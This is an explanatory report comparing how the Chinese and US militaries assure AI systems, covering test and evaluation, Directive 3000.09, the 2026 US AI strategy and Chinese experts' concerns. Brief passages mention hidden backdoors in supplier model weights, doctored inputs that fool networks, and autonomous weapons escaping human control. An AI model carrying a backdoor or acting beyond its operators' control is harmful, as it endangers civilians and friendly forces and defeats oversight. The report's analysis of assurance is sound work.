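# How the Chinese and US militaries assure their AI systems

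## What does it mean to assure a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone footage, plan routes, detect network intrusions and steer uncrewed aircraft. Before a commander relies on such a system, somebody has to find out whether it will do its job and what else it might do. Engineers call this work assurance. It involves gathering evidence and building an argument from it to give people justified confidence that a system will behave as intended in the conditions where they will use it.

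China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the US Department of Defense (DoD) both have to assure their AI systems, and both are investing heavily in AI. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, put DoD's portfolio for autonomy and AI at $13.4 billion for fiscal year 2026. A military may want assurance of two different things. The first is that a weapon will find and hit the enemy even in difficult conditions, such as dust or jamming. The second is that the weapon won't attack people it shouldn't. The question behind this comparison is whether the two militaries care mainly about the first.

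Most of the evidence comes from test and evaluation: running a system under chosen conditions, measuring what it does and judging the result against requirements. The argument linking this evidence to a claim matters as much as the tests. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), describes an assurance case as a structure of claims, arguments, evidence and "defeaters", meaning anything that would overturn a claim. For example, the claim might be that a recognizer rarely mistakes a truck for a tank in the desert. The evidence is a set of test photographs, and the argument is that they resemble the desert where the system will be used. A defeater would be finding that all the photographs were taken at noon.

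### Why a trained model is harder to assure than ordinary software

Ordinary software consists of rules written by a programmer, so an inspector can read them, trace each one back to a requirement, and check the pieces as the team assembles them. Engineers draw this process as a V, with requirements getting more specific down the left side and checks covering larger assemblies up the right. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, discusses the engineer Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning does not fit the V, because its results are statistical and the checks between stages need firmer ones.

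To train a model, engineers collect examples, perhaps millions of labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until the outputs match the labels. The finished model contains no written rule for what a tank looks like. Its behavior comes from the data, so the quality of the data limits what anyone can promise about that behavior.

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report by a committee advising the US Air Force, describes two requirements for good training data. The data must be sound, meaning that each example is legitimate, and complete, meaning that the examples cover everything the system might meet. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events leave few records and events that have not happened yet leave none. Developers can fill gaps with simulated data, but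 they first have to find the gaps, which the committee called incredibly challenging. Even then, a model can act in unexpected ways when the terrain, the weather or the enemy changes.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new conditions. Retraining produces a new version, which testers must evaluate before anyone deploys it, and the cycle continues for as long as the model stays in service. Some systems also keep learning during use, so they change even while they are being tested. The committee preferred to speak of justified confidence over time rather than trust, which sounds like a yes-or-no matter. In its account, users build confidence on low-risk tasks before they rely on a system for dangerous ones, and the process never ends.

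Product certifiers have run into the same problem. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, a vendor's claim is essentially a list of features, such as encryption methods and key sizes, and the evaluator checks each item. A classifier has no such list. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations go wrong, points out that evaluators discover a learned component's characteristic failures, whereas other components' failures can be specified in advance. It treats what to require of a classifier as an open problem.

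Nobody can try every input to a large conventional program either, but testers can read its code to find the rules that govern untested inputs, which they cannot do with a trained model. Lugo and Davis add that a model bought from a supplier may carry a hidden backdoor in its weights, and reading the weights will not reveal it the way reading code sometimes can.

Zhao, following work by the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, recommends making assurance easier by relying less on the model and more on the components around it, such as monitors that run alongside it, simple guards that block forbidden actions, and backups that work on different principles. A team may then be able to assure a whole weapon system even if it cannot fully assure the neural network inside. It therefore matters whether a writer's claim is about a model or about the system that contains it.

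### Reliability, safety, security and robustness

Four properties recur throughout this report. Reliability is how dependably a system does its task, and combat reliability is how dependably it does so under battlefield conditions, including enemy interference. Safety is freedom from unacceptable unintended harm to civilians, friendly forces, operators or the wider peace. A missile that kills the crew it was aimed at is not unsafe in this sense, because the harm was intended. Security is protection against people who want to break, steal or subvert the system. Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change, whether because of fog or an enemy decoy.

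Chinese writers mostly use the same concepts, but the everyday word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, defines safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security as concerning the harm its surroundings may do to the system. His example is a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then covertly installs a software update that changes the threshold at which the car recognizes an object, and the car crashes. The crash is a safety problem caused by a security problem, the attack. If the review documents call both of them *anquan* problems, Zhao argues, the reviewers may check the hazard analysis and never ask for an analysis of attackers.

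*Anquan* has a broader meaning in civilian use. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) discusses the pledge alongside the civilian regulator's standards for chatbots and similar services, whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". A Chinese promise of *anquan* AI could therefore refer to preventing accidents, keeping out hackers or protecting political stability. The political meaning is less likely when the promise is about a weapon, but either of the other two could still be intended.

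Two glossaries best show how these translations are used. Since 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and in August 2024 each side published its own definitions of military AI terms. Two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and retired officers from its National Defense University worked on Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), so it is a good guide to how informed Chinese specialists use these words, though it does not bind the PLA. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) likewise states that the American experts' definitions are not official.

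| Chinese term | Usual English | Where the meaning slips |
|---|---|---|
| 可靠 | reliable | The Tsinghua definition includes some resistance to malicious attack and a fallback for serious problems |
| 安全 | safe, secure | One word for both ideas, and no entry of its own in the 2024 Tsinghua glossary |
| 鲁棒性 | robustness | A borrowing from the sound of the English word; also without an entry, though resistance to attack appears under reliability and predictability |
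| 可信 | trustworthy, credible | An umbrella for AI that is explainable, controllable, reliable, robust and predictable; the Tsinghua group heads its entry with the close variant 可信赖 |
| 可控 | controllable, manageable | People can direct, supervise, suspend or end what the system does; "manageable" sounds weaker |

A translator's word choice can determine whether a Chinese text seems to be about safety or security. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024) quotes a Chinese government paper that calls for autonomous weapons to be 安全、可靠、可控, which the English version gives as "secure, reliable, manageable". In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the same three words, quoted from a civilian governance framework, are translated as "safe, reliable, and controllable". An English reader could take the first as a security policy and the second as a safety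 policy, but the Chinese wording alone supports neither conclusion.

English terms also overlap. One of DoD's ethical principles for AI is that systems be "reliable", and the version Brookings reproduces includes testing their "safety, security, and effectiveness". The American "reliable" therefore covers safety, while the Chinese 可靠 covers much of security, so counting how often each side uses the word would show very little about which side cares more for civilians.

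### Tanks and trucks

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between combat performance and safety. A drone's target recognizer scans a region with 100 enemy tanks and 5,000 civilian trucks. It scores every vehicle on how much it resembles a tank and reports a tank whenever the score passes a threshold, which an engineer can set high or low.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
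| Tanks found, of 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Trucks reported as tanks, of 5,000 | 10 (0.2%) | 50 (1%) |
| Share of "tank" reports that are really trucks | about 10% | about 34% |
| Vehicles labelled correctly overall | 99.7% | 99.0% |

Loosening the threshold finds three more tanks but puts forty more truck drivers in danger. A tank-hunting unit would naturally count the tanks found and judge the system improved, while the drivers would count the trucks wrongly flagged, which have increased fivefold. Overall accuracy barely reflects the change, because trucks so outnumber tanks that even a small error rate among them produces many errors. In a region with 50,000 trucks, the same model at the looser setting would flag 500 of them.

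The trade-off is less simple than the table suggests. A missile fired at a truck can't be used elsewhere in the fight, so a commander who is short of missiles has a military reason to prefer the strict setting. A false report also need not kill anyone if a person checks the image and has time to do it properly. The danger therefore depends on the whole system around the recognizer, which the table's numbers don't describe.

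Safety takes more testing than performance. If the testers had only 100 trucks to drive past the drone, the recognizer at the looser setting would have about a 37% chance (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times) of passing with a perfect score. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.2%, the testers would need about 1,500 trucks in a row without an error, and those trucks would have to resemble the ones in the war zone.

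Some failures are failures of both safety and combat reliability. If the recognizer reports a friendly tank on the same road as hostile and the unit fires, the death of the crew is a safety failure by any definition, while the lost tank and wasted missile are a failure of combat reliability. A military author's complaint about friendly fire therefore does not, on its own, show which of the two concerns the author more. Harm to civilians is the better test, because an army can inflict it and still win the battle.

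The example leaves three questions open, and the evidence from both countries has to answer them.

1. Whose harm counts as a failure? If the test report has a line for missed tanks and none for trucks, the forty extra drivers never appear in it.
2. May better combat performance offset danger to others? The law of war already allows some weighing, since its rule of proportionality compares expected civilian harm with military advantage in an attack. A requirement could still cap the truck error at 0.2% however many tanks a looser setting would find.
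3. Who can refuse to field the system? A bad test result changes nothing unless somebody has the authority to act on it and some independence from the people who want the weapon.

### Who sets the rules, tests and does the research

In the United States, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads AI policy and guidance across the Department of Defense. The Army, Navy and Air Force run program offices that buy systems and arrange most of their testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who is independent of those offices, oversees tests in realistic conditions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research, including work on how to assure systems that learn.

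The Department of Defense now has two names. The department's own article, *President Trump renames DOD to Department of War* (Olay, 2025), reports that an executive order of September 5, 2025 made "Department of War" a secondary title. Only Congress can make the change official. The House voted for it in July 2026, but the Senate had not yet approved its version of the defense bill when PBS published *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming*. Recent documents may use either name for the same institution.

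In China, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, commands the PLA. The commission's Equipment Development Department manages weapons development and purchasing, and its Science and Technology Commission promotes new technology. The Academy of Military Science links new technology to ideas about how to fight with it, and the National University of Defense Technology does much of the engineering research. The Information Support Force, one of three forces that came out of a 2024 reorganization, is responsible for the networks and data on which military AI depends. Companies and institutes in the state defense industry design many of the systems, and their engineers publish much of the technical writing.

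### The unequal public record

Most of the US rules are public. Lugo and Davis list twenty documents that a DoD office may have to consult when it buys software containing AI, from department-wide instructions to the CDAO's testing guidance. These documents show what officials ask for, but they are much weaker evidence of what program offices do. When Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI program through the rules, they found the AI-specific controls scattered across supplementary papers, which leaves each office to interpret them for itself. Detailed test results for real weapons are also often classified.

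For China the balance is nearly the reverse, with few published rules and a great many articles. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the most useful survey of these articles. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA personnel wrote 20 of those, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at non-PLA universities 12; most of the rest gave no affiliation.

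Bresnick acknowledges that his sources have limits. Authors outside the PLA may know little about secret programs, and authors inside it may know little about one another's programs or lack permission to write about what they know. Censors can remove articles, and authors can censor themselves. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacks it. That is sensible, but it probably treats some routine advice as evidence of weakness. But these authors were writing in Chinese for colleagues, so they had little reason to tailor their claims to foreign readers.

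Comparisons of the two countries often set an American regulation beside a Chinese professor's opinion. Neither is sure evidence of what a military does, since American units may not follow a binding regulation, and a professor, even a candid one, may have no influence on the PLA. If researchers find no Chinese document that limits how many trucks a target-recognition system may mistake for tanks, the PLA may have no such limit, or it may not have made the limit public.

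## What do the two militaries officially require of an AI system?

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and its later rules still refer back to them. In substance they are:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain answerable for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
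- Traceable: the people involved understand the technology well enough for their jobs and can audit its methods, data sources and design.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: engineers design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off a system that misbehaves.

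If developers have tested the tank-spotting drone's recognizer only in the desert, the reliability principle implies that a commander who wants to use it over a forest should ask for new tests. The governability principle requires that the unit be able to switch it off once it starts flagging trucks as tanks. Neither principle sets an acceptable error rate, so two offices could follow both and still disagree about whether 50 trucks in 5,000 is too many.

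In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six tenets for applying the principles, under the name Responsible AI. They concern the department more than its AI systems, and cover governance, troops' trust in the AI they use ("warfighter trust"), the process of developing and buying AI, the validation of requirements, the workforce, and cooperation with industry, universities and allies.

A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to offices across the department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the results in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the CDAO provides guidance, while the military services and agencies do the work with staff and money they must find themselves. One of the first tasks they completed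 was appointing people to lead the remaining work. Because the lines of effort are tasks for offices, completing them does not show that any particular system is fit to use.

In January 2023, nearly three years after adopting its AI principles, the department was still instructing officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for them.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the most specific public American rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

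Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive bans neither kind, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment well before the weapon engages a target, for instance when a commander decides to release it over a certain area for a certain time.

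The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and an autonomous weapon, as it defines the term, can attack without one. Officials sometimes make the rule sound stricter. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a defense official maintained that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop".

Unless an exemption applies, the directive requires three senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to do so again before anyone fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding decision.

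Before development, they must verify that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. They must also check that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to "non-targets", that the weapon is designed to resist tampering and hacking, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Finally, they must see a test plan whose rigor matches the harm an unintended attack could do.

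Before fielding, testers must have completed, not just planned, an assessment of the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. They must also have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need training and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Somebody must also monitor for changes in the environment, the data or the way units use the weapon that could cause it to fail.

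Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or drones by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles, or systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. All of them still need testing and legal review. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records a provision Congress enacted on notification of these waivers.

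A modified version of an approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. When engineers keep retraining a model, it is hard to say when many small changes have added up to a substantial one, and the directive leaves this to judgment. It does require testers to check, after each later change, that critical safety features still work.

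All these steps are meant to reduce the probability and consequences of "unintended engagements". The term covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Attacking a truck that the recognizer mistook for a tank therefore counts as a failure, even if the unit wins the battle.

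The directive is less clear about how many such failures are too many. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Some such clause is unavoidable, because any weapon that fires can hit the wrong target. But the clause lets the needs of the mission influence how much danger to bystanders is acceptable, and the directive gives no figure. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the figures may exist in unpublished department documents.

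The directive also leaves out much military AI, because it does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. If the tank recognizer flew on an unarmed scout drone and sent its reports to a headquarters, it could fall outside the directive, even though a mistaken report might get a truck driver killed. The ethical principles would still apply.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) raises a related doubt about where the directive would place AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. It also describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition of a specific target group does not settle whether a swarm that then hunts the tanks one by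 one is still attacking the group the commander selected or is choosing its own targets. If it is choosing its own targets, the weapon should have gone through senior review.

The department may have to settle it soon. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department until September 3, or 90 days, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. No updated version appears to have been published by early December, although the department could have signed one without releasing it. The latest publicly known text is therefore from January 2023.

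### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy in which the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. Each project's intended users were to carry out a first demonstration within six months.

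The strategy treats military AI as a race and concludes from this that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment. In AI research, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals people intended it to have, which is very close to what assurance is supposed to establish.

The strategy's metrics follow the same priority. The CDAO has to track how quickly the projects deploy AI and complete their development cycles, how much people use each system, and how it affects missions. Usage and mission impact will largely determine which systems keep their funding. None of the metrics the strategy names covers errors, accidents or harm to civilians. A careful measure of mission impact could count the trucks hit by mistake, since each one also wastes a missile, but the strategy doesn't require this. A separate classified annex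 may contain other metrics.

The department also wants to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for buying them. These are mostly general-purpose models rather than the software inside a missile. But every new version still needs its own evaluation, and a month is a short time to evaluate a model if it will help plan attacks.

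The strategy's list of "blockers" that officials must eliminate covers data sharing, security authorizations, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". Responsible AI has its own section later in the strategy, although Defense One (2026) described it and ethical considerations as being among the blockers. The entry on testing matters more for assurance. It could mean removing obstacles that slow testers down, such as a shortage of test ranges, or treating the tests themselves as the obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second reading.

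To remove such barriers, the strategy orders the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. Much of Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, but the strategy doesn't specify whether the board may waive those parts. The same under secretary sits on the panel that approves autonomous weapons for development. According to GAO, the CDAO has also reported to this under secretary since August 2025; it previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. One office therefore helps decide whether to approve autonomous weapons, supervises AI policy, and is responsible for removing barriers.

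A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" changes the emphasis of responsible AI. Models must not contain ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and the department must use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services were to include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The department responded with coercive measures against the company that the magazine called unprecedented.

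The new "any lawful use" language overrides a supplier's restrictions on how its model is used, whether the supplier set them on ethical grounds or because it doubts the model is good enough for the job. The law of war still forbids attacks on civilians, whatever a contract allows. The government argues that it, not the supplier, should decide on lawful uses, and that a supplier able to withhold a system in wartime is itself a danger.

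The White House's June memorandum makes that concern part of assurance. National security agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company or adversary can disable or alter it without the government's approval. The memorandum defines those four qualities and security, but not safety. It mentions harm to civilians once, in its opening section, as something that precise AI-enabled operations can reduce.

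### Was Responsible AI always about speed?

One could argue that January 2026 changed little, because the department had only ever wanted Responsible AI as a way to get AI into use faster. There is good evidence for this. The 2022 Pathway justified the program by arguing that trust overcomes hesitancy and so speeds adoption. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also easing policy barriers.

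The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, and grew from 15 pages to 24. But experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. They said it turned a vague review into a procedure that a program office could complete, and that developers are more likely to ask for permission when they know how to get it.

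The argument doesn't explain the rest of the directive. If speed were the only aim, the department would have no reason to require two rounds of senior approval, or to make a weapon break off an attack that it can't finish as its commander intended. One of the flowchart's final boxes reads "Do not develop or field the system". The reviewers' checklist includes risks to non-targets in their own right, without mentioning whether addressing them helps adoption.

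The US texts contain real safety duties, and officials defended the wider program partly by promising that it would save time. That was a sensible way to persuade impatient commanders, but it left the program vulnerable to new leaders who decide that careful testing slows adoption. The duties in the directive have a firmer basis, which is the harm an unintended attack would do. As far as the public record shows, they remained in force after January 2026, though the update that the president ordered could still change them. The memorandum says the update is meant to adopt AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", and it doesn't mention unintended engagements.

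### What China has made public

China's most authoritative recent statement emphasizes combat capability. On July 30, 2026, Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, told a Politburo study session that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system". *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called combat capability the ultimate objective of military modernization and the criterion for testing it. He also asked for rigorous "combat-oriented test and evaluation".

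Chinese writers call this the combat effectiveness standard (战斗力标准), and it predates the current enthusiasm for AI. Xi told the party congress in 2017 that the armed forces must treat combat capability as the criterion for all their work. The standard applies to training, organization and purchasing as much as to algorithms, and is partly meant to discourage officers from staging exercises for show. PLA testers can therefore learn from it what matters most, but not what else to measure. An American secretary who asks for a "more lethal" force gives much the same kind of guidance, but that guidance supplements a published directive about unintended engagements.

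The Chinese texts that deal directly with safety are addressed to other governments. In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. The paper urges states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also calls on them to keep weapons under human control, ensure that people can suspend them at any time, reduce collateral casualties, and avoid using immature technology that could have serious consequences.

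A working paper of July 2022, written for the same treaty's talks on autonomous weapons, divides such weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

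An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must stay under human control, let people suspend it at any time, and comply with the basic rules of the law of war.

On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, so hardly any weapon qualifies. No army wants a machine that it can't stop and that attacks everyone, including its own soldiers. A drone swarm that chose its own human targets would fall outside the definition as long as its operators could recall it. Under Directive 3000.09, the same swarm would need senior approval twice. The directive forbids no weapons, but it requires a review for a much larger class of them than the Chinese paper would forbid.

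The US government has not wanted an international list of forbidden weapons either. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on November 16 that both countries looked set to oppose a push to negotiate legally binding rules.

| Text | Who has to follow it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles, 2020 | DoD personnel | Judgment, limited bias, traceability, testing within defined uses, a way to switch systems off |
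| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | All DoD components, unless the deputy secretary waives the senior review | Human judgment, realistic tests, senior approval, fewer unintended engagements |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | All DoD components | Speed, usage, mission impact, no supplier limits on lawful use |
| China's position paper, 2021 | Nobody directly; it is an appeal to all states | Human control, restraint, fewer collateral casualties |
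| China's working paper, 2022 | Nobody directly; it is a negotiating position | A ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons |
| Xi's statement, July 2026 | The whole PLA, as political direction | Combat capability as the test of modernization |

Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon for American forces and specifies what they have to check. China seems to have no public equivalent for the PLA. The PLA may well have an unpublished one, since state media sometimes announce a military regulation without printing the full text.

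China has one relevant public obligation. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China joined in 1983, requires members to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. The United States never ratified the protocol, but US directives require a legal review of new weapons. It is not publicly known how the PLA carries out its reviews or whether it has ever rejected an autonomous weapon.

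### Are the Chinese statements only for foreigners?

The 2021 and 2022 papers do not bind any Chinese unit, so a skeptic can dismiss them as diplomacy that makes China look responsible and pressures the United States without committing China to much. One way to test this is to check whether the PLA tells its own people the same things in *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, whose main readers are Chinese soldiers and officers.

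Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number explicitly stating that the human commander has final authority over operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of the rise reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, which went from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same years. The share of AI articles that included the statement rose only from about 5% to 6%, but it did not fall as coverage grew.

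The keyword search measures how often the newspaper uses certain language, and it could misread individual articles. Lim also points out that the newspaper publishes nothing without official authorization. The counts are therefore evidence of the message the institution has chosen to repeat, not of what officers think in private.

China's diplomats and its military newspaper both insist on human control, which is enough to reject the simplest version of the skeptic's argument. The newspaper was already doing so in 2018, well before either UN paper. But they give different reasons. The diplomatic papers link human control to the law of war and to reducing civilian casualties, while the newspaper articles that Lim describes argue that a commander must decide because only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. The newspaper also says commanders may delegate limited autonomy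 to machines as long as they keep the authority to step in.

An officer could sincerely hold this view about command while giving little thought to harm to civilians. Lim's search terms covered AI, command and party control, so the counts don't show how often the newspaper discusses such harm. Requiring a person to decide also doesn't guarantee that the person decides well. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of two of the PLA's most experienced commanders, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Lim argues that the PLA is insisting that commanders are irreplaceable just as it is running out of such commanders.

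Two *PLA Daily* articles from the autumn of 2026 give combat reasons for taking care over AI. *军规先于算法* ("Military Rules Before Algorithms"), published around the start of October, opens by arguing that a technical advantage does not automatically become real combat capability, although its title suggests a call for legal or ethical limits. It adds that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command rather than through technology alone. *浅析AI赋能机理* ("A Brief Analysis of How AI Empowers"), published a month later, describes studying how AI helps an army as a key to releasing combat effectiveness and gaining an advantage in battle.

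Two articles are a small sample, and a newspaper for soldiers will naturally talk about winning, but the articles do fit the standard that Xi set in July. They also support what Chinese diplomats tell the UN about human control. Comparable domestic evidence on protecting civilians would be a PLA text that tells officers to reject or withdraw an effective system if it endangers bystanders.

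## What harms do experts in each country expect from unreliable military AI?

Specialists writing for their colleagues are often franker about failure than officials writing rules. This is true of the 59 Chinese journal articles that Bresnick examined most closely, over three-quarters of which appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other parts of the state.

Bresnick's search favored people who study how wars start over engineers who are trying to improve a missile, though the results include technical papers. He searched titles and abstracts in CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, for pairs of keywords such as "deterrence" and "machine learning". Six of his seven pairs involved deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, which roughly means that nuclear-armed rivals have no reason to strike first. The seventh was for AI and weapons in general.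 After he removed the irrelevant results, 130 articles remained.

Bresnick makes no claim that these authors influence the PLA. He also set aside what they wrote about staffing and operational concepts.

### Why the Chinese authors distrust the technology

Bresnick grouped the authors' doubts under the properties that make up trustworthy AI, and added bias.

| Property | What the authors complained about | What they thought could follow |
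|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Machine learning is a "black box" whose reasoning people cannot follow | Users distrust the output; particular danger in nuclear command and early warning |
| Controllability | People may be unable to control AI completely | Danger to society, and a need to restrict deployment |
| Reliability | Current AI, including autonomous weapons, is not dependable enough | Harder to use in war; a greater chance of conflict between great powers |
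| Robustness and security | Networks trained on particular datasets are easy to fool with doctored inputs | Greater vulnerability to deception |
| Predictability | Nobody can be sure what a system built on neural networks will do | More accidents and mistakes |
| Bias | Skewed results, especially from image recognition | Misjudgments and false alarms |

Explainability accounts for eight of his twenty examples and bias for only one. He chose the examples as illustrations, so the numbers don't measure how worried the authors were. Explainability still matters a great deal for assurance, because without knowing why a recognizer labelled a truck as a tank, nobody can tell whether the mistake was a fluke or will happen with every truck of that model.

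The bias row could mislead an American reader, because in American debates bias often means unfair treatment of a group of people. The Chinese article behind this row is about intelligence gathering and stability between great powers, and it warns that a skewed algorithm could raise a false alarm.

Bresnick's endnotes also show that some of these worries came from reading about the United States. Seven of the twenty examples rest at least partly on articles whose titles are about American military AI or, in one case, American and Russian nuclear systems. One 2020 article by Zeng Zilin, on how the US military was adopting AI, supports five of those seven, including both examples on robustness. Any similarity between Chinese and American complaints is partly due to Chinese authors studying the American ones.

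Complaints about data are more specific to China. The PLA has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data for training models, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exists only on paper. Others doubted that anyone could label battlefield data reliably even if the PLA had it, because an enemy would try to deceive the people collecting it.

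### Four kinds of harm

Most authors Bresnick cites thought that AI and related technologies could undermine strategic stability, and they described several ways this might happen. A biased system could report an attack that isn't happening. Commanders could lose control of an autonomous weapon during a crisis. Hackers could corrupt or take over a military network so quickly that the victim responds before working out what happened. Some authors feared that cyber or autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons and their command systems could persuade a government that it has to use its weapons or lose them.

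Experts also wrote about civilian deaths. Some argued that AI can't make value judgments or tell combatants from non-combatants. Others wrote that it is hard to tell military from civilian ships in crowded waters, and treated this as a problem with sensors. Solving it would save both fishermen's lives and missiles, so we can't tell from this complaint alone whether they were concerned about civilian deaths or wasted missiles.

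Bresnick reports that experts fear attacks on friendly forces as well as harm to civilians. They think both could result from autonomous systems that people can't explain, predict or control. He gives much less detail about friendly fire than about escalation, perhaps because of the keywords he used.

The remaining harm is military failure. A system may fail in conditions its training data didn't cover, or soldiers may refuse to use it because they don't trust it. Some authors also worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Soldiers who have never seen good evidence of where a system fails may reject its correct answers and accept its wrong ones, which is partly why these authors also complained about the PLA's testing and standards.

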